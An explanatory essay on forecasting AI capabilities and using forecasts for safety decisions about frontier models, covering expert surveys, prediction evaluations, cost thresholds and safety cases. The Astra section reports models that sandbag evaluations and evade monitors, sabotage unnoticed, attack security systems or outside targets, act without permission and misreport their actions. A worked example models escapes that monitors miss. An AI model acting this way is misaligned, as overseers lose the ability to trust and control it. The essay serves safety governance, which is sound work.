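The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

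The 14% forecast of the score was clearly wrong, because the question's rules mean the final answer will be at least 33%. The result is weaker evidence about ability. A reader of the post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, which made three different problems between them. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could plausibly have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The institute's broader conclusion is still convincing, because it had found the same error on the three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

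### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The group included many figures so that it could check the scenario later, and in February 2026 it graded the predictions for 2025.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expressed each result as a pace. If the scenario reaches some level in six months and the world takes eight, the world is moving at 75% of the predicted pace. It put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

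The 65% depends on how the AI Futures Project averaged its results. Averaging all 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected, and the AI Futures Project thinks compute is a weaker sign of how fast AI is improving. It therefore averaged by category, which is reasonable and lowered the grade. One of the lowest marks, for how much AI speeds up AI research, came partly from a bad estimate of the speedup in early 2025. The AI Futures Project made that estimate before METR published its finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and now thinks it was too high, which made the later growth look too small.

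By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to 70 to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). But it had also dropped some predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The scenario also included predictions that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of 2026 and that the public would worry much more about AI, and neither had happened.

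The authors use the grade to correct their forecast. At 65% of the original pace, the takeover of AI research they had forecast for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes the pace stays at 65%, but they expect growth in computing power to slow down, which moves the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Why the errors point both ways

Some of the disagreement comes from who is forecasting. Jessica Taylor collects public predictions and checks them each year. Of the twelve about 2025 she evaluates in *2025 in AI predictions*, about nine overestimated progress. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%. Taylor warns that people who expect a lot are more likely to publish striking predictions about the near future. In 2023, she herself predicted that models would still fail a kind of word puzzle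 that they went on to solve. The institute's panel is very different, because its members answer questions chosen by the organisers rather than volunteering predictions only when they have something dramatic to say.

The S-shape of benchmark scores also causes forecasting errors. When scores on a new benchmark are near zero, forecasters tend to expect them to stay there and guess too low, as the experts did on LiveCodeBench Pro. Extrapolating from the steep part of the curve produces forecasts that are too high, which is one plausible reason why both *AI 2027* and the survey overshot on SWE-bench Verified.

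People may also predict a test result correctly but misjudge its consequences. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most biology experts and superforecasters thought that no AI model would match a team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, though one apparently already had. They underestimated a test score, whereas the forecasters in the trial by Hong and colleagues overestimated how much a model could help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

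Some forecasters also start from stale figures. The survey gave respondents a revenue of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

A developer therefore can't correct expert forecasts of AI by moving them all up or all down. A correction might work for one narrow kind of question, such as scores on new benchmarks, if there are enough past cases to measure the usual error.

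### Language models as forecasters

Language models can forecast far more questions than a panel of experts can, and at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that models had overtaken members of the public at forecasting real-world events, but not superforecasters. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from early 2025, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

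Testing a model on past events is harder, because it may have read the answer in training. Researchers can restrict the questions to events after the training data ends. But a model with a search engine may still find the answer, even when the search is limited to older pages, because websites update them.

In 2025 Jungsoo Park and colleagues asked language models to predict benchmark scores from a written description of the task and the model to be tested. The forecasting models saw none of the test questions. The researchers removed identifying details from the descriptions and blocked the search tool from returning the paper that contained the result. On tasks scored by accuracy, the most confident forecasts were off by an average of 8.7 points. In a stricter check, the researchers asked about new experiments before search engines had indexed the papers, and GPT-5 still did better than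 a trivial guess.

An error of 8.7 points is about the same as the 8.2 that Pimpale and colleagues got from release dates alone, though the tasks were different and Park's figure leaves out the less confident forecasts. Forecasts with an error of this size would be good enough for deciding which experiments to run, but not for deciding whether a model is safe.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) set an easier task, which was to say which of two research ideas had worked better in published experiments. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and given a tool for finding related papers, was right 77% of the time on cases from papers published after the model's training data ended. Models without this training, including o3, did no better than guessing. On ideas about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%.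 On unpublished ideas, where no answer could have leaked, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Part of the drop from 77% may be due to leaks or to patterns in how people write up successful ideas, though unpublished ideas may also be harder to judge.

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) showed language models and neuroscientists pairs of summaries of neuroscience papers, each pair containing the real summary and a copy with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none. But choosing between two finished summaries is much easier than predicting a result from an experiment's design, since the real summary may be more coherent than the altered one.

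So far, language models are moderately good at predicting results that resemble published ones. They had trouble predicting flat scores in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. This may be because people write about improvements more often than about failures, so the training data contains too little about runs that brought no improvement.

### Prediction evaluations

Most of these records measure how well outsiders predict AI progress. A regulator would also like to know how well a developer understands its own model. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes a direct test of this called a *prediction evaluation*. In the paper's main example, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model.

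1. The developer submits the model with the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs.
3. The developer gets a detailed description of the new tests, in a monitored setting where it cannot run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. Somebody runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

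If the developer's forecasts are little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations, and the regulator has reason to doubt its safety claims too. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations are similar, but they were voluntary, and OpenAI chose what to measure and did the grading itself.

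Beating 50% would prove little if the model succeeds on most of the tests, since the developer could predict success every time. Chan's suggestion would deal with this by comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. The regulator would also need many tests, because someone who guesses at random on 20 evenly balanced questions gets 12 or more right about a quarter of the time.

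Chan raises several objections to his own proposal. The regulator could run the extra tests and skip the predictions. If the model behaves safely in all the tests, it may not matter that some of the details surprised the developer. Everybody might also predict badly, in which case the regulator would learn little about any particular developer. The organisers also have to decide how much to disclose about the tests. If they disclose too little, a developer will fail even if it understands its model well, but a developer that can run similar tests in private doesn't need to predict anything.

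The most awkward problem is setting the penalty. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Suppose the penalty is 4 points for a wrong "no" and 1 point for a wrong "yes", and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can do some dangerous task. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points for saying "no" and 0.7 points for saying "yes". The developer will say "yes" to this and to everything else with a chance above 20%, so the regulator will learn less about what the developer believes. Chan suggests marking the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

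A regulator could avoid much of this by asking for probabilities and grading them with a proper score, under which a developer can expect to score best by reporting what it believes. The regulator could then decide for itself how cautiously to respond to a 30% chance. The developer might still understate a probability to help get its model approved, so the penalty for a bad score would have to outweigh the value of an early release.

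## Using forecasts to decide about an untested frontier model

If a model has a 30% chance of some dangerous ability, a regulator's response should depend on whether the developer is about to train the model, use it inside the company or sell it. These steps carry different risks and leave different things to forecast.

### Training, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During training the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet know how the model will behave. The model's alignment matters more once employees and customers give it wider access.

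| Decision | What the developer can measure | What it still has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Small runs, scores of earlier models | Almost everything about the finished model |
| Continue training | Saved copies of the unfinished model | What the rest of the run will add |
| Use it inside the company | Test scores, replays of old internal tasks | Behaviour on long tasks with real tools |
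| Release it | All of these, plus a period of internal use | Misuse by strangers, rare failures, new kinds of use |

Anthropic faced all of these decisions in autumn 2026. It delayed its next pretraining run, limited internal use of one model while testing continued, and postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help build the next one, which would give it time to replace some forecasts with measurements.

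Employees give a model real files, passwords and network access, so internal use carries risks that are easy to underrate because no customer is involved. In the summer of 2026, unauthorized actions by AI agents tested developers' earlier assessments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that limited internal use of one model revealed failures its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. By September, OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before broader use inside the company.

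### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs c, and would avert an average loss of m if the model turns out to cross some threshold of danger. If the chance of crossing is p, the precaution saves p × m on average, so it is worth taking when

p > c/m

If an isolated computing cluster costs $20 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion, the loss is fifty times the cost, so the developer should build the cluster if the chance of that loss is above 2%. A developer who waits until the danger is likely will wait far too long. METR set its upper bound on OpenAI's time horizons at a level that 2.5% of its simulated futures exceeded, which is about right for this kind of decision.

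The rule also means that most alarms should be false. When a well-calibrated developer acts on a 2% chance, the model will not have crossed the threshold 49 times in 50. If nearly all of a company's alarms prove correct, it is probably raising them too late.

The same forecast can justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. Cancelling a training run costs far more, so it is justified only if the chance of danger is much higher. Precautions also have drawbacks besides expense. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

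Nobody knows m, but the rule can often be applied without a precise value. If the chance of crossing is 10% and the precaution costs $20 million, it is worthwhile whenever m exceeds $200 million, and people can often agree that a loss would be larger than that without agreeing how large. This fails when some of them think that m includes the end of civilisation. The rule then justifies almost any precaution against almost any probability, and people end up arguing about whether a probability of one in a million means anything, the question that Ord and colleagues raised about collider safety.

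A more practical difficulty is that the developer pays c while other people suffer most of m. If only a tenth of the loss would fall on the company, its own threshold would be 20% instead of 2%. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi discusses damage done during training and accepts some expected damage to outsiders if it is bounded and OpenAI can and does pay for it. He treats unbounded damage as a different matter. Compensation would bring the company's threshold closer to society's, except for harms that leave nobody to compensate.

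Precautions can also fail. If a precaution works with probability e, the rule becomes p > c/(e·m), so a safeguard that works half the time raises the threshold from 2% to 4%. Estimating e requires another forecast. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, but a success rate per request is a poor estimate of e against an attacker who keeps trying.

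Delay is a special case because its disadvantages depend on what competitors do. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a less careful rival takes the lead, a delay may avert less harm than the developer expected. Shared standards would reduce this problem, so even people who disagree about p and m have a reason to support them.

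### Thresholds and triggers

To use the rule, a developer needs a threshold and a way to tell that a model may be approaching it. The earliest frameworks relied on compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time *effective compute* doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Under their first policies, Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind would aim to test at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's rule would call for three tests and each of the others would call for one.

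A compute trigger relies on a forecast that a model will not become dangerous between one test and the next. Critics of wide steps between tests pointed out that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged within a fivefold increase in compute. Post-training could also improve a model without setting off a compute trigger. In addition to the trigger in its draft, OpenAI gave its preparedness team the job of forecasting risks and reporting regularly to an internal advisory group.

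OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version the company applied to Astra, has two thresholds. A model that reaches *High* needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development, so OpenAI has to know that a model will be Critical before it finishes building it. The framework tracks only dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that the danger is measurable. Long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests did not qualify in 2025, and OpenAI listed them for further research. Leaving them out is reasonable for a rule that depends on tests, but they are the dangers for which forecasts would be most useful.

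METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards proved inadequate, and they typically called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Whether such conditions bind a company depends on who decides if they have been met. Amodei's condition for starting pretraining in January, for example, includes no number that outsiders can check.

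Developers sometimes need to act on a danger before a test can confirm it. In late 2025, OpenAI's models were improving quickly on cybersecurity tests. The company expected this to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach the capability level it calls High. In cybersecurity, a High model can attack well-defended systems through flaws their makers don't know about, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

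The newest proposal is for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations, and that the criteria for crossing the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity is calculated directly from loss, which ladders forecast well, so a developer could predict quite reliably, before training, whether a model will cross a perplexity limit.

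A limit based on perplexity is weak because perplexity tracks danger poorly, although developers can forecast it well. Pachocki acknowledges, according to InfoCom, that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also measured its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A good limit would need a proxy that developers can forecast and that also tracks the harm.

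Forecasts are an explicit part of European AI rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which can happen before training ends. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act published in July 2025, developers define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, for under-elicitation and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

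These provisions are among the few that require a company to commit itself before a model exists, and a regulator could later score the dates with the same formula as any other range. They require less for models used inside a company. OpenAI's framework for complying with the EU rules and a Californian law applies the full risk process to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

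### Astra, August to September 2026

The Astra case shows how quickly a forecast can turn into a measurement. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two sources for the conclusion: evaluations from the previous few days and the judgement of experts. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

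- it can find and exploit *zero-day* flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller models for evidence of alignment, much as a developer uses a ladder of smaller models to forecast a larger model's loss. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

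On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It discovered new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

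| Date | Evidence or claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Preliminary test scores | Measurement of a proxy |
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | Forecast of what fuller tests would show |
| 1 September | Perfect score on ExploitBench | Measurement of a proxy, possibly inflated |
| 1 September | New attacks on a browser and an operating system | Measurement of part of the definition |
| 1 September | Astra could do the same to many critical systems | Inference from a few systems |
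| 1 September | The safeguards are good enough for release | Forecast |

The classification looks sound to me only in the sense that any reasonable reader would draw it from those results.

It goes somewhat beyond them, because a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI also describes Astra as working without a person guiding each step, which is weaker than saying it works without human intervention.

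The August warning therefore proved right, or nearly so, but "cannot rule out" is hard to grade as a forecast. It could mean a 3% chance or a 60% chance, and a developer who says it about every model will have warned about every dangerous one. A probability would have let outsiders compare the warning with later ones and judge whether the precautions matched the stated risk.

The warning also came late. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but the company gave the warning only after it had trained and tested the model. Some of the work it paused on 7 August had proceeded without the controls it now considered necessary. Only a forecast made before training could have prevented this, and OpenAI's published planning assumption was for High, one level too low.

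On 1 September, the effectiveness of the safeguards could still only be forecast. OpenAI had built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, a model that made no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, and that limit would apply only under the same conditions. Astra did attack outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, where the conditions were different.

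GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about what it had done than its predecessor, Astra, and more inclined to press ahead without permission, according to an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems that thezvi quotes. A forecaster who extrapolated from Astra's improvement over Sol would have expected the new model to be better aligned still. OpenAI cancelled the release. The tests worked, but OpenAI could run them only because it had already trained the model.

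### Safety cases before training

Requiring a *safety case* makes a developer argue for safety in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them to decide whether to develop AI systems, as well as whether to deploy them.

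*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a model is safe by what makes a catastrophe unlikely. The model may be unable to cause one, outside controls may be strong enough to stop it, or the model may be trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the paper adds a fourth argument, which relies on the advice of other AI systems that people have reason to trust. After Astra's results in September, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks, so it had to rely on controls and trustworthiness, which are harder to establish with a test score.

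On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes how it would work:

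1. The training team documents how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
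5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

This is difficult because the model will change during the run that the case is meant to cover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run consists of a million tasks. At the start, the model tries to escape its test environment in one task in 10,000, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and the monitor misses one escape in 20. At those rates, the expected number of unnoticed escapes over the run is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05. If by the end the model tries ten times as often, each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, and the monitor is twice as likely to miss an escape, the expected rate is a hundred times higher, or five unnoticed escapes per million tasks.

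A case based on tests of the starting model could therefore become inaccurate by the end of training. It would need to include forecasts of what the model will be able to do by the next check, what it will try to do, and whether containment and monitoring will still work against it. Monitoring is especially doubtful because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Frequent checks reduce the problem, because it is easier to forecast the next few days of training than the whole run.

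thezvi thinks that fully carrying out the proposal would be a large improvement, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He objects to its habit of listing risks one by one, which is also how Castle Bravo's designers missed a reaction. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when something stops it. This would help forecasters too, since attempts are more common than successes and reveal a rising trend sooner.

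Outsiders have begun to examine some of these claims. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the plan for Apollo to place a team of six in the company for four months. The team will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Most of this concerns what has already happened, so a regulator who also wanted to know whether OpenAI can predict how its next model will behave could add a prediction evaluation of the kind Chan proposes.

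### A worked decision

Suppose a developer is about to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one and worries that the new model could break into well-defended networks. The numbers that follow are invented.

*Target quantity.* The developer has 100 private intrusion tasks that no model has seen. Its security experts judge that a model would need much stronger containment if it could solve more than 20% of such tasks with the best tools an attacker could give it. The developer therefore forecasts the finished model's success rate on these tasks with those tools.

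A ladder of small training runs, tested with hints, gives a forecast score of 6%, while an extrapolation from the company's earlier finished models gives 24%. These two proxies share almost no training runs, so their errors should be largely unrelated, but a flaw in the 100 tasks would distort both forecasts.

*Interval.* Scores near zero cannot fall much but can rise a lot, so the developer works with log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. On this scale the threshold of 20% is −1.39, and the two forecasts are −2.75 and −1.15. Backtests put the standard error at 0.6 for the ladder and 0.8 for the extrapolation. The disagreement is 1.6, where the combined errors would typically produce about 1.0, so it is large but not alarming. The developer weights each forecast by one over its error squared:

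combined forecast = (−2.75/0.6² − 1.15/0.8²) / (1/0.6² + 1/0.8²) ≈ −2.18

This corresponds to a score of 10%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 20%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 5%.

The large model will go through a new kind of reinforcement learning that none of the small runs included, so the forecast falls partly outside the ladder's domain of validity. The developer therefore doubles the ladder's error to 1.2 and repeats the calculation.

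| | Forecast score | Standard error (log-odds) | Chance of exceeding 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder alone | 6% | 0.6 | 1% |
| Earlier models alone | 24% | 0.8 | 61% |
| Combined | 10% | 0.48 | 5% |
| Combined after the domain check | 16% | 0.67 | 35% |

Doubling the error is a judgement, but the result does not depend closely on it. Raising the error by half instead would still give a chance of about 21%. The new training method is also more likely to raise the score than lower it, so even 35% may be too low.

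The combined forecast is now 0.26 below the threshold on the log-odds scale, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The ratio of this margin to the uncertainty is about 0.4, and a weapons laboratory would regard 1 as the minimum.

An isolated cluster would cost $20 million, and the developer thinks it would have a 50% chance of averting a $1 billion loss if the model crosses the threshold. The cluster is therefore worth building if the chance of crossing is above 4%. Before the domain check that chance was 5%, and the decision was close. Now it is 35%, and the decision is easy because the cluster would avert an expected $175 million. Cancelling the run would cost $400 million and, with the cluster in place, could avert only the remaining $500 million of loss, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of crossing were above 80%. The developer builds the cluster and starts training.

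Before training, the developer writes down what would reverse the decision, so that nobody can adjust the standard afterwards. If it can repeat the small runs with the new reinforcement learning while the cluster is still being built, and the new forecast is 5% with the original error of 0.6, the combined chance falls to about 3% and the cluster is no longer worth its cost.

Once the model is finished, the developer can test it on the 100 tasks. Suppose it solves seven. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is then about 13%, which is under the threshold, but an attacker with better tools might double the rate to 26%, which is over it. With four successes, the limit is about 9%, or 18% after doubling. The developer therefore agrees to lift the restrictions for internal use only if the model still solves four tasks or fewer after further training on similar tasks to bring out any hidden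 ability. If it solves more than 20, the developer keeps the restrictions and does not release the model until it has tested safeguards against outside attackers.
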